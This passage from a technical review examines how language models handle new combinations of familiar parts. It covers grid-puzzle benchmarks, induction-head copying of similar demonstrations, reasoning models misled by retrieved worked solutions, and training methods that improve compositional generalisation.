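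The clearest comparisons of familiar and new combinations come from grid puzzles. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 10×10 grids with one or two coloured objects. Each puzzle has three hidden rules, one that depends on an object's shape, one on its colour and one on whether a marker object is present. For instance, objects of one shape might rotate clockwise, objects of one colour might move one cell right, and objects near the marker might grow to the left.

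The prompt has 12 demonstrations, two for each single rule and two for each pair of rules. The test object triggers all three rules at once. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models three demonstrations of the full triple. They counted an answer as correct only if every cell was right:

| Model | Triple demonstrated | Only single rules and pairs demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
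| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8B model trained on similar puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same 8B model, also fine-tuned on the test demonstrations | not tested | 78.2% |
| 5.7-million-parameter network | 99.9% | 78.3% |

o3-mini lost nearly all of its accuracy when it had to build the triple itself. It applied only one rule in 31% of its wrong answers and only two in another 13%, much like the models that failed to swap the words. GPT-4o's errors were less informative because 79% of them were shapes that fit neither a single rule nor a pair of rules.

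The 5.7-million-parameter network is tiny by comparison, but it was trained on this kind of task. Mondorf and colleagues used meta-learning, which here means training on about 83,000 puzzles whose rules kept changing. The network couldn't memorise what each colour or shape meant, so it had to learn each puzzle's rules from the demonstrations. It was then tested on triples of transformations that had not appeared in its training, and averaged 86.7% over four splits of the data.

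Even this network relied heavily on partial combinations. It still scored 75.3% without the demonstrations of single rules, but only 21.0% without the demonstrations of pairs. Adding one rule to a familiar pair is evidently much easier than combining three separate rules.

Ordinary training didn't have this effect. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on a single, fixed set of rules, it learned the training data almost perfectly but got none of the new triples right, though the test had only 20 items. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues found a similar result with four kinds of small network, each trained on 100,000 examples. The networks solved 17% to 81% of puzzles with familiar combinations and at most 0.1% of those with new pairs.

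The same team also tested larger, pretrained models on their puzzles, which use 28 moves such as rotating, mirroring or cropping an object. Each prompt had five demonstrations, labelled with the moves they used, and then a test grid with a list of moves to apply. The labels were either descriptive names, such as `rotate90`, or codes, such as `t1`. If the combination was new, the prompt said so and told the model to work out each move independently. These are the numbers of puzzles solved, out of 50 unless noted:

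| Model | Named moves: demonstrated, new | Coded moves: demonstrated, new |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39, 14 | 28, 18 |
| OpenAI o3 | 19, 4 | 13, 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1T2 | 8, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 7 of 48, 0 of 47 | 1 of 49, 0 of 46 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

With named moves, Gemini had an absolute gap of 50 points and a relative gap of 64%, too large to be due to chance. With codes, the absolute gap was only 20 points, mainly because Gemini solved fewer puzzles with demonstrated combinations.

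Some of the gap may come from differences in how hard the moves are. Gemini solved 24 of 50 puzzles with longer new sequences of named moves, but only 14 with new pairs. Extra steps should make a puzzle harder, so the pairs in the test probably included some difficult moves. Using the same test puzzles in both conditions, as Hosseini and colleagues did, would remove this difference in difficulty.

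Gemini 3 Pro is among the newest models tested in the five studies, and Google has since released newer ones, so these results can't show how often current models fail this way.

### Unclear rules and too few demonstrations

A model can also fail because the demonstrations don't make the rules clear. This is a serious problem in one experiment by McPheat and colleagues, which replaced direction words with invented ones. The prompt gave each demonstration in the invented language and then in English. With one sentence, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 37% and o4-mini's from 99% to 51%. With two sentences, GPT-4o scored 14%, about the same as guessing.

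A story with one sentence leaves hardly anything to combine, so the models had mostly failed to learn the words, though the researchers treat this as a failure of systematicity. An and colleagues saw a similar drop when they used invented symbols on CoFe.

The prompt is also inconsistent. In one sentence, "voure" means "right", but in another from the same story, the English translation puts the object at 6:00, which is below. Elsewhere, "meanion" means "below" and "unclust" means "left", yet "meanion unclust" is translated as "over". Most directions have two invented words. A person might struggle to learn the language from this prompt, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model can combine parts it has been shown.

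The rules in *Compositional-ARC* are more consistent, but the order in which they apply can matter. For example, one rule might rotate a horizontal bar of two cells by 90 degrees, and another might extend it to the left. Extending the bar and then rotating it gives a column of three cells, while rotating it and then extending it gives a two-by-two square. The prompt described the transformations as happening "simultaneously", so the models had to infer the order from the demonstrations of pairs.

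Still, the demonstrations contained a lot of usable information. Fine-tuning on them raised the 8B model's score from 0.7% to 78.2%. The fine-tuned model had an advantage over the prompted models, because it trained on the demonstrations from the whole test set and could learn such conventions from thousands of other puzzles.

Five demonstrations may have been too few for the puzzles in *COGITAO*. Some moves have details that aren't clear from their names. For example, one move fills the holes in an object with the next colour in a fixed cycle of nine. A model that hasn't worked out the cycle will get the whole grid wrong, even if it combines the moves correctly. In one version of the test, the demonstrations never showed a move by itself. In that version, Gemini solved 11 of 50 new combinations when the moves had names and 4 of 49 when they had codes.

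### Reading grids and room to reason

Trouble with grids explains part of the low scores. Most models received each grid as rows of numbers, which makes shapes hard to follow. In *Compositional-ARC*, GPT-4o almost always got the colours right but got only 57% of the shapes right, even when the prompt demonstrated the full triple. Adding a picture of the puzzle lowered its accuracy from 22.3% to 19.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 30.1% to 17.2%.

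But difficulty with grids can't explain why o3-mini fell from 64.0% to 0.5%, since both conditions used the same kind of grid. Gemini 3 Pro also did fairly well on unfamiliar grids when it didn't have to combine moves in a new way. With named moves, it solved 34 of 50 puzzles on larger grids than those in the demonstrations, and 33 of 50 with more objects. The tests with word pairs and stories had no grids.

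Limited room to reason better explains the failures of some models. The prompts for both sets of puzzles asked for only the final grid, so GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to apply several rules without writing down any intermediate result. The reasoning model o3-mini can work through the steps before it answers, but Mondorf and colleagues ran it at low reasoning effort to save money. Its score of 0.5% might have been higher with more effort.

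Other results suggest that writing out the steps helps. Codex did far better on long SCAN commands when least-to-most prompting had it solve them in pieces. In the word-pair tests, Llama 3.3 made about a third as many errors when the demonstrations included the intermediate step.

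## Why can a similar example lead a model to a wrong answer?

Language models have internal components that find an earlier stretch of text like the current one and copy what came after it. This copying gives the right answer when a demonstration contains the needed combination, but it can give a wrong one when the demonstration is only similar. By intervening directly in small and older models, researchers have shown that it causes errors on new combinations. Those tests use invented words, and nobody appears to have traced the same mechanism in the kitchen-video or text-to-program experiments. Reasoning models also lose accuracy when the prompt contains similar worked solutions, but the evidence that copying is the cause is weaker.

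### Copying what came next

In a transformer, components called attention heads gather information at each token from the tokens before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied one kind, the induction head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next when A appears again.

This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, uses these records to find the token that came after the earlier A and raises that token's probability.

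Suppose a made-up code writes "cut" as K, "wash" as M, "onion" as R and "celery" as T. A model has to translate "cut celery" and has already written K:

| Demonstrations | Answer so far | What followed K earlier | Correct next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cut celery = K T`, `wash onion = M R` | `cut celery = K` | T | T |
| `cut onion = K R`, `wash celery = M T` | `cut celery = K` | R | T |

Copying completes the translation in the first case but produces the code for "cut onion" in the second. The induction head does the same thing both times, and both prompts contain all four symbols. To get the second case right, the model has to work out the symbol for "celery" from the other demonstration and put it after K.

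Olsson and colleagues also proposed that large models have looser versions of induction heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. A model could then copy from a demonstration that doesn't share the question's exact words. They removed heads from small models made only of attention layers and showed that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in those models. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. For example, induction heads form at the same point in training when in-context learning suddenly improves.

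Later work added causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions of synthetic sequences to chance level. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. But copying also depends on other parts of the model. In the small models studied in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the feed-forward block in the same layer as the top induction head hurt copying about as much as removing the head itself, or more.

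### How heads together carry out a rule

A model can continue a repeated pattern by finding where the current token appeared earlier and copying the token that followed it. This rule works even for tokens the model never saw together in training. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) studied how models learn it in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. They trained tiny transformers on random sequences in which a segment of 10 to 19 symbols appeared twice, then tested them on longer segments with different symbol frequencies. A model with one attention layer learned only which symbols were common. A model with two layers did the same at first, but after about 2,000 training steps it abruptly learned to copy, even on the test sequences.

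At the same moment, the first layer's output aligned with what the second layer could read. The rule needs both layers, because one tracks positions and the other matches tokens. The model didn't learn the rule within 20,000 steps when the training data had fewer than about 740 different repeated segments, though it could memorise the segments if there were few enough.

Larger models have many heads of both kinds. Song and colleagues found that these heads pass information through a small shared part of the model's internal representation. Removing that part from the calculations of a quarter of the attention heads greatly reduced copying accuracy, while keeping just that part reduced it only slightly.

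They also removed induction heads from models doing ordinary tasks. When models sorted objects into sports, plants and animals, removing 50 induction heads did little harm. When arbitrary symbols replaced the category names, so that the models had to learn the labels from the demonstrations, removing those heads hurt accuracy much more than removing random ones. On school mathematics problems with worked examples, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 89% to 51% without 250 induction heads, but only to 87% without 250 random heads.

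These causal results show that useful in-context learning depends on the same heads that could copy a near match. They don't show how models handle new combinations of familiar parts, because the tests changed the symbols or the lengths instead.

### A test that separates copying from composing

On most tests, a right answer could come from either copying or composing. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed one where the two lead to different answers. Each prompt defines word endings for four features, shows three of the four possible combinations, and asks for the missing one. A shortened version looks like this:

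| Kind of line | Examples |
|---|---|
| Single features | `small dap = dap-il`, `big trum = trum-or`, `one fen = fen-um`, `many pab = pab-nak` |
| Combinations shown | `small one gib = gib-il-um`, `small many vok = vok-il-nak`, `big one zud = zud-or-um` |
| Question | `big many wug =` |

"Big" adds "-or" and "many" adds "-nak", so the correct answer is "wug-or-nak". The closest example is "big one", and copying its second ending gives the wrong answer, "wug-or-um". This is a small compositional split inside the prompt. The words and endings change every time, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

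Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = probability of the copied answer / (probability of the copied answer + probability of the correct answer)

Of 17 models, six scored at least 0.70 and so favoured copying. Eight scored at most 0.30, and three fell in between. These are five of them:

| Model | P(copy) | Ranked the correct answer first of four | Wrote the correct answer | Wrote the copied answer |
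|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Size alone doesn't explain which models copy, since Pythia 12B copies and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B composes. Five of the six copying models are from the Pythia family, released in 2023, and the sixth has only half a billion parameters. None of the 17 models tested has more than 13 billion. Copying on a test this simple may therefore be rare in current large models.

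Models also didn't always write the correct answer when they favoured it over the copied one. OLMo-2 7B stopped after a single ending on 63% of prompts, much like the models that applied only one of two skills in the word-pair tests.

### Blocking the closest example

To find out which words controlled the answers, Yang and colleagues stopped models from attending to chosen words in the prompt when answering. Pythia 2.8B normally favoured the copied answer by about 8 to 1, but it favoured the correct answer by about 13 to 1 when it couldn't attend to the second ending in the closest example (both odds are geometric averages over the prompts). Qwen3 8B depended on the question instead, and favoured the copied answer when it couldn't attend to the word "many" there.

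Deleting the most similar example from the prompt also made Pythia 2.8B favour the correct answer, while deleting unrelated lines had almost no effect. So for this model, that example caused it to favour the wrong answer.

Removing the cause was not enough to produce the right answer. Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of Pythia 2.8B's 16 strongest induction heads with outputs from other prompts. The model then chose the second ending correctly 49% of the time, up from 18%, when it was given the answer up to that point. Its accuracy at writing the whole word rose only from 5% to 11%.

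Pythia models represent what the question asks for, but they can rarely produce the requested combination unless it appears in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "many" with that of "one", Pythia models wrote the newly requested form on 59% to 69% of prompts that had shown that combination, but on at most 8% of prompts that hadn't. Qwen3 8B wrote it on 91% of the prompts that hadn't.

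### Learning to compose

OLMo-2 7B is useful for studying how this ability develops because its makers released copies saved throughout training. Yang and colleagues tested these and estimated when each ability passed a fixed threshold:

| What the model does | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Gives the right ending for a single size word | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
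| Gives the right ending for a single number word | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the requested word than on the copied ending | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination on 15% of prompts | about 3.6 trillion |

The model had all the parts more than a trillion training tokens before it could reliably pick out the right combination. The blocking tests show cause and effect within each saved copy, but the order of events doesn't prove that one change led to the next. The order also varied, since the shift in control and the rise in accuracy came at about the same time in a version with short codes instead of word endings.

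The training experiments are better evidence of what makes a model compose. Levy and colleagues had found that training T5 with very similar demonstrations taught it to copy too much. Yang and colleagues looked for training that would reduce copying. They trained SmolLM2 1.7B on another billion tokens, and in one run they replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents containing definitions of endings followed by requests for combinations. P(copy) was 0.006 after that run, compared with about 0.84 after training on ordinary text, and the model wrote the missing form on 99.4% of prompts instead of 1.3%. Real passages that only define a term and later use it had no such effect.

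Discouraging copying didn't work either. In a smaller version of the model, a training penalty reduced ten copying heads' attention to the closest ending from roughly 0.3 to below 0.01, but the model still never wrote the missing form.

In the smaller model, synthetic documents that showed every requested combination on another word worked about as well as those that left combinations out. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on prompts of this kind, it first relied far more on the closest example, then switched to the requested word. Training with the answer in view can therefore lead a model to copy or to compose, depending partly on how long the training lasts.

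The models learned a narrow skill. Yang and colleagues gave similar training to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each then wrote the missing form on at least 91% of prompts. But none met the researchers' standard for improvement on other composition tasks, and OLMo-2's score on a version of SCAN fell by 17 to 22 points.

### Inside a model that composes

The order of examples during training can also affect how a model solves a combined task. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained small eight-layer transformers to calculate

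y = b^(a^x) mod 59

where "mod 59" means the remainder after dividing by 59. The prompt never gives a and b, so the model has to infer them from examples. With 7 in place of 59, and a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2, the inner power is 3² = 9. Powers of 5 repeat every six steps when divided by 7, so 5⁹ leaves the same remainder as 5³, which is 6. The useful intermediate value is therefore 3, the remainder of 9 after division by 6.

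One set of models trained on sequences that contained examples of a^x, then examples of b^x, then the combined task. The other set saw the combined task and the simple tasks only in separate sequences. The test was a compositional split, with pairs of a and b that were missing from training.

Both kinds of model reached high accuracy, but those trained with the simple tasks first made fewer errors and could usually answer the first combined question before seeing any combined example. Lee and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the intermediate values from the models' activations. The classifiers worked well for the models trained with the simple tasks first, especially in layers 5 and 6, and less well for the others.

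The classifiers show only that the information is present, and Lee and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They also changed the input, giving simple examples for one pair of values and combined questions for another. Models trained on 10 examples of each simple task and four combined ones failed completely on this input, so they must have been using the simple examples. Models trained on four examples of each simple task and 16 combined ones improved slightly as they saw more combined examples, which suggests they used a mixture of methods.

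*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) traces the complete set of attention heads behind a compositional task in one small model, and changes the model's behaviour by editing the activations involved. This is causal evidence about composition itself, but it comes from a model built for the purpose. It does not show that putting simple tasks first would help a large pretrained model.

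### Similar worked solutions and reasoning models

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Harm to Help* that similar demonstrations hurt the performance of reasoning models, even though these models have more chance to notice that a demonstration doesn't fit. The team tested three Qwen3 models and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, each with a full solution written by DeepSeek-R1.

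Demonstrations lowered every model's accuracy. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell by roughly 6% to 16% with one demonstration and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it fell by 1% to 5% with one demonstration and by 4% to 8% with three.

In one case, the question was about choosing chairs in a row of 16 so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides. Chairs 1 and 2 could be chosen together, but chairs 1, 2 and 3 could not. The example shown to the model had a stricter rule, which banned neighbouring pairs, and the model applied that rule to the chairs.

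A second case is less convincing. The question asked for the digits 1 to 8 to be arranged into a number divisible by 22, and the demonstration used the same digits to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. The model copied a step that splits the digits into two groups with sums of about 18, and concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues call this a misapplied shortcut, but the conclusion is true if the number uses each digit once. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. Because the total is even, the difference must also be even, so it can only be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require four of the digits to add up to 7, but the four smallest add up to 10. The model may have skipped this reasoning, but the copied step did not lead it to a false conclusion.

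This explanation rests on cases like these, not on measurements inside the models. Wang and colleagues also compared similar demonstrations with none, rather than with random ones, so the losses may have little to do with similarity. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, put three random worked solutions in the prompt and got mixed results on a set of mathematics problems. Ministral 3 8B fell from 87.5% to 68.1% and Qwen3 8B from 83.2% to 79.8%, while Gemma 4 E4B rose from 67.7% to 77.9%. Huang and colleagues did compare similar examples with random ones in their image tests, and their one reasoning model did worse with the similar ones.

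Wang and colleagues' remedy, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the demonstration away from the final solution. The model first lists how the two questions are alike and how they differ. It then works out which methods from the demonstration should carry over. Finally, it solves the question with only those notes in the prompt. An extended version adds rounds of self-correction. These are the AIME scores, with majority votes over repeated attempts without demonstrations for comparison:

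| Model | One attempt | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 32 | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 42.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |

The basic method also raised GPT-4.1 from 34% to 48% and beat a vote among three answers, which processes the question the same number of times. But on AIME, a vote among 32 answers did slightly better than the extended version with roughly comparable computation, so much of the extended version's gain may come from extra computation. On GPQA, the extended version did better for two of the three models. Neither benchmark holds out combinations, so the remedy is untested on compositional failures.

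### Similar demonstrations for a robot

A demonstration can also be similar and simply not useful. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, tested this on a model that controls a simulated robot arm and takes demonstrations in its prompt. Each of 19 tasks had 20 demonstrations, and the researchers chose five in different ways. To measure usefulness, they ran 600 trials per task with random sets of five and estimated how much each demonstration contributed to success. They then tested the choices from new starting positions:

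| Five demonstrations chosen by | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest measured usefulness | 66.4% |
| Similarity to the starting scene | 55.7% |
| Chance | 55.5% |
| Lowest measured usefulness | 43.8% |

The main result looks sound. Li and colleagues list six interim conclusions that they withdrew after taking more measurements. Several had been drawn from too few tasks or a single sample. They did not withdraw the finding that choosing demonstrations for usefulness works better than choosing them for similarity, and the advantage was about as large on 12 additional tasks (10.2 points) as on the first seven (11.8). But the result comes from a single version of one model, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers chose ten demonstrations instead of five. The robot also still retrieved the most similar moments from whichever demonstrations it had.

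Changing the demonstrations changed the success rate, which is causal evidence that the choice matters. It doesn't show that similarity misleads the robot, because similar demonstrations did no worse than random ones. Choosing by similarity worked well for finding the right task when the scenes looked different. But when Li and colleagues pooled the demonstrations of two tasks that shared a scene and differed only in the goal, about half of the five most similar ones were for the wrong task. Success with similar demonstrations from this mixed pool was 52.5% on one task and 35.0% on the other, compared with 70.0% and 47.5% when the pool contained only the right task. Each of these scores comes from only 40 trials, and the experiment didn't test new combinations of familiar goals and objects.

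## What do the remaining gaps show about how pretrained models generalise?

The gaps show that models do best on new combinations that closely resemble familiar ones, but not that they can't compose. There are three main explanations. Models may match patterns and generalise only as far as their data allows. They may be able to compose but need the right training or context to do it. The tests may also create part of the gap. Each explains some of the results, and more than one can be true. Most of the evidence comes from small networks or from models that are now well behind the best, so it can't establish how the strongest current models generalise.

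### How far the data reaches

If models only match patterns, it should be possible to predict from the training data which new combinations they will get wrong. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, found a rule that predicts this fairly well. They fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of BART, a similar model from Meta, on compositional splits of five semantic parsing datasets. The four models were all correct or all wrong on 75% to 87% of the test items, depending on the dataset. If their errors had fallen at random, they would have agreed on only 16% to 57% of the items. An item's difficulty must therefore depend mostly on the item and the training data.

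Their rule looks at the local structures in the correct program, each with two to four symbols. A structure that never occurs in training makes the program hard, unless the training set has a similar one. Two structures count as similar if they differ in only one symbol and the two symbols occur in similar surroundings. In one example, `exists` and `most` appear inside the same functions, an overlap of 100%, and share one of the two functions that appear inside them, an overlap of 50%. Their similarity is the average, 75%. The score for a whole program is:

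easiness = the lowest value, over all its structures, of the similarity to the closest structure in training

A structure that occurs in training has a similarity of 1, so a single unfamiliar structure can make a long program hard.

Bogin and colleagues then checked how often the rule ranked a solved item above an unsolved one. It did so 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset. Guessing would do so half the time, and ranking by program length did little better. The rule's scores use the structure size that worked best on each dataset, which inflates them slightly. With two-symbol structures on every dataset, its lowest score was 68%.

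The rule also fits what Levy and colleagues found with Codex, which most often failed on requests containing structures missing from the training set. But T5-Large got 88% of the test items right on two of the datasets, even though none of the test programs occurred in training. Joining familiar structures into a new program is a kind of composition, even if the model struggles when one of the structures is new.

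Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give pattern matching an exact definition. In their simplest task, each input has three symbols. One hidden rule combines the first two, and another combines the result with the third. Here is an invented example:

| Third symbol | Answer after "A B" | Answer after "C D" |
|---|---|---|
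| P | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 7 | 7 |
| R | 2 | not in training |

"A B" and "C D" lead to the same answer in both contexts they share, so a learner can treat them as interchangeable and answer 2. A training set's coverage is every input a learner can reach from the examples through such substitutions. The number of shared contexts, here two, measures how strong the evidence for a substitution is.

Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on random rules with 50 symbols. Within the coverage, the model quickly learned items with many shared contexts, while its accuracy on items with few improved late or not at all. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, which is chance. We can learn little about the model from that second result, because each of those items included a step that was missing from training, and with random rules no learner could have worked out the answer.

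The result within the coverage is more informative, because one shared context was enough in principle to determine an answer but often not enough in practice. So the data can determine the answer for a new combination and still contain too few examples for the model to learn it. Making the network about 20 times larger, up to 1.5 billion parameters, didn't change how quickly the amount of data needed grew with the number of symbols.

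These experiments leave out much of what a model could learn from real language. Chang and colleagues used random rules so that only substitution would help. They list other ways to generalise, such as using a + b = b + a, which would let a learner go beyond the coverage. Their theory describes the limits of pattern matching, but it doesn't show that large pretrained models have no other method.

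### New sequences that do the same thing

Some apparent successes at composition may also be pattern matching. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply several functions to a string of letters, then tested them on new sequences of the same functions. One function sorts the letters, and another moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet. Applied to "cab", both orders give the same result:

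| Order | First step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then shift | abc | bcd |
| Shift, then sort | dbc | bcd |

A model trained on functions in one order has already learned nearly everything it needs for the other order, even though that sequence is new. Pruthi and colleagues found that this overlap explained most of the success of models trained only on final answers. Those models' accuracy fell to almost zero when the test set had no sequence equivalent to one in training.

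The test is strict because it treats two sequences as equivalent if they give the same output on as little as 1% of inputs. Splitting the data this way removes many loosely related sequences as well as true equivalents. A model that had learned to apply each function in turn should still have succeeded.

Even models trained to write out each intermediate result did worse when the test put functions in positions, or next to other functions, where they had rarely appeared in training. Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Its accuracy on new combinations rose significantly when the fine-tuning data included programs equivalent to those in the test. This suggests that better coverage in the training data can help a pretrained model too, although Llama 3 dates from 2024.

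### What changes with training

The argument that models can compose, given the right training, relies on experiments that change the training but keep the type of network. Han and Padó (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*, trained a transformer from scratch on long sequences of examples in random order. For each example, the network could use the earlier ones. At test time, it received randomly selected training examples before the test item, so the method didn't depend on finding similar examples.

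In some runs on SCAN, Han and Padó also used label shuffling to stop the network from memorising answers. They swapped the output symbols from one sequence to the next, much as Spilsbury and colleagues did with the actions in gSCAN. These are the scores on new combinations:

| Training | SCAN, split 1 | SCAN, split 2 | SCAN, split 3 | COGS | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example at a time | 21.8% | 25.6% | 19.7% | 51.9% | 37.4% |
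| Sequences of examples | 60.4% | 53.3% | 50.7% | 75.7% | 40.8% |
| Sequences with shuffled labels | 71.2% | 74.8% | 38.7% | not tested | not tested |

The SCAN and GeoQuery splits all maximise compound divergence. With the same network and data, training on sequences more than doubled accuracy on all three SCAN splits. Accuracy also rose as the network received more examples at test time, so it was using them. Shuffling helped on two splits and hurt on the hardest one, though some of these scores varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 13 points. The benefit was larger and clearer in gSCAN.

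The method also raised the accuracy of a pretrained model, GPT-2, from 42.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 84.7% on the first SCAN split, and from 49.6% to 71.5% on the second. But the gain on GeoQuery was only about three points, and a standard network with a different design had already scored 80% on COGS without the method. Han and Padó don't report accuracy on familiar combinations, so the size of the remaining gaps is unknown.

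Reinforcement learning is a different way to change the training. It rewards a complete answer, while ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each symbol of the reference answer in turn. Fu and Liu got modest gains from it on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ, and they also looked at where those gains came from. They let each model answer ten times and counted an item as solved if any answer was right. These scores appear to be for Llama 3.1 8B:

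| Training | CFQ: one answer | CFQ: any of ten | SCAN, longer outputs: one answer | SCAN, longer outputs: any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 77.9% | 83.3% | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| Reward for exact match | 81.6% | 83.4% | 18.6% | 23.8% |
| Reward with partial credit | 83.4% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 24.4% |

With ten attempts, the three versions are almost equal. The fine-tuned model could already produce most of the answers that reinforcement learning seemed to add, but it often ranked a wrong answer higher. Fu and Liu found a possible reason on CFQ and GeoQuery, where the wrong answers of fine-tuned models contained more three-symbol sequences that were common in the training data. This looks like the same tendency to copy familiar pieces that models showed in the tests of similar demonstrations.

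So the model could solve some items but didn't do so reliably. But for most of the long SCAN commands, the correct answer didn't appear in ten attempts with either kind of training. Fu and Liu also compared the pattern in which actions repeat, ignoring which actions they were. On this measure, the model trained with partial credit matched the reference at an average of 92% of positions, yet it got only 23% of the outputs completely right. Exact match counts a long output as wrong even if it has only a few small errors, so it doesn't show how much of the pattern the model got right.

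### Training on combined answers

A model can also train on its own answers to easy problems to learn harder ones. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14-million-parameter transformers. In one task, the network learned to find a route through a single room. A program then connected several rooms, joined the network's routes through them, and trained the network to solve the larger map directly. Over 12 rounds, the maps grew to 13 rooms. A network that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on maps with two to 13 rooms. One that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%, because its early mistakes became part of the training data.

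Two of their other tasks show what the network could and could not infer from incomplete data. In the addition task, the program built long sums by placing short ones side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, where 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 give 3377. It fails for 1160 + 2245, where it would give 33105 instead of 3405, because 60 + 45 = 105 carries a one into the first half. Shin and colleagues removed all such cases from the training data, but the network still solved many of them in the test. The training data still included carrying within the shorter sums, and the network may have learned to apply it in other positions.

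The second task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six ones, but neither half has a run longer than four. The program therefore never supplied a correct label for a run that grew across the join. The network didn't go beyond its training data on this task, and its accuracy fell almost to zero when the joined run was three symbols longer than any run in either half. Both tasks had missing combinations, but the results differed, perhaps because the training data included carrying elsewhere but not the longer runs.

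These results make it hard to separate the claim that models match patterns from the claim that they need the right training. Better training usually gives a model more kinds of combination to learn from, which also extends its coverage. Patel and colleagues concluded that earlier work had underestimated standard networks, because changing the training examples alone produced near-perfect results on SCAN's "jump" test. But pattern matching could also explain that result, if the new examples extended the model's coverage to the test. The addition task is better evidence for composition, since the program had removed every case of the kind being tested.

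Some researchers have looked inside models for abilities that their answers don't show. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested models such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2 on what follows from a phrase. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Simple classifiers could predict the right answers from the models' internal states better than chance, while the models' own answers were inconsistent and didn't reliably improve with size.

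This is weak evidence for a hidden ability to compose. As Dhar and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier can find information that the model never uses. The task scores are also hard to interpret. On one dataset, three models have exactly the same score, 78.49, which suggests that each model repeated one answer for nearly every question. The instruction-tuned Llama 2 scored 18.01 on that dataset, while the base version scored 77.97, but the tuned model may just have switched to a different default answer.

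### When pretraining has already shown the combination

Tests can also make composition look better or worse than it is. With a pretrained model, the most obvious problem is exposure. COGS withholds "hedgehog" as an object, but T5 has surely read sentences such as "Emma liked the hedgehog". In 2022, researchers measured the effect by replacing the withheld words with invented strings such as "bahufowu", or with tokens newly added to T5's vocabulary. They then fine-tuned T5 on the altered data and tested each word both in its familiar role and in a new one:

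| Withheld words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English words | 97% | 96% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| Newly added tokens | 38–79% | 7–37% |

Exposure clearly raised the original scores. Accuracy on all the new sentences in COGS, including those with new structures, fell from 83% to 64–69% when the tests used invented strings.

But the invented strings lowered accuracy in familiar roles by about as much as in new ones. Most of that drop therefore seems to come from difficulty with strange words, and there is no sign that T5 was worse at using them in a new role. The newly added tokens did produce a gap of 31 to 43 points between familiar and new roles, but this may understate how well T5 generalises. A small T5 without any pretraining scored 87% on these tokens in new roles, while the fully pretrained version scored 33%. Pretraining apparently made it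 harder for the network to treat an added token like an ordinary word, a limitation that doesn't affect normal text.

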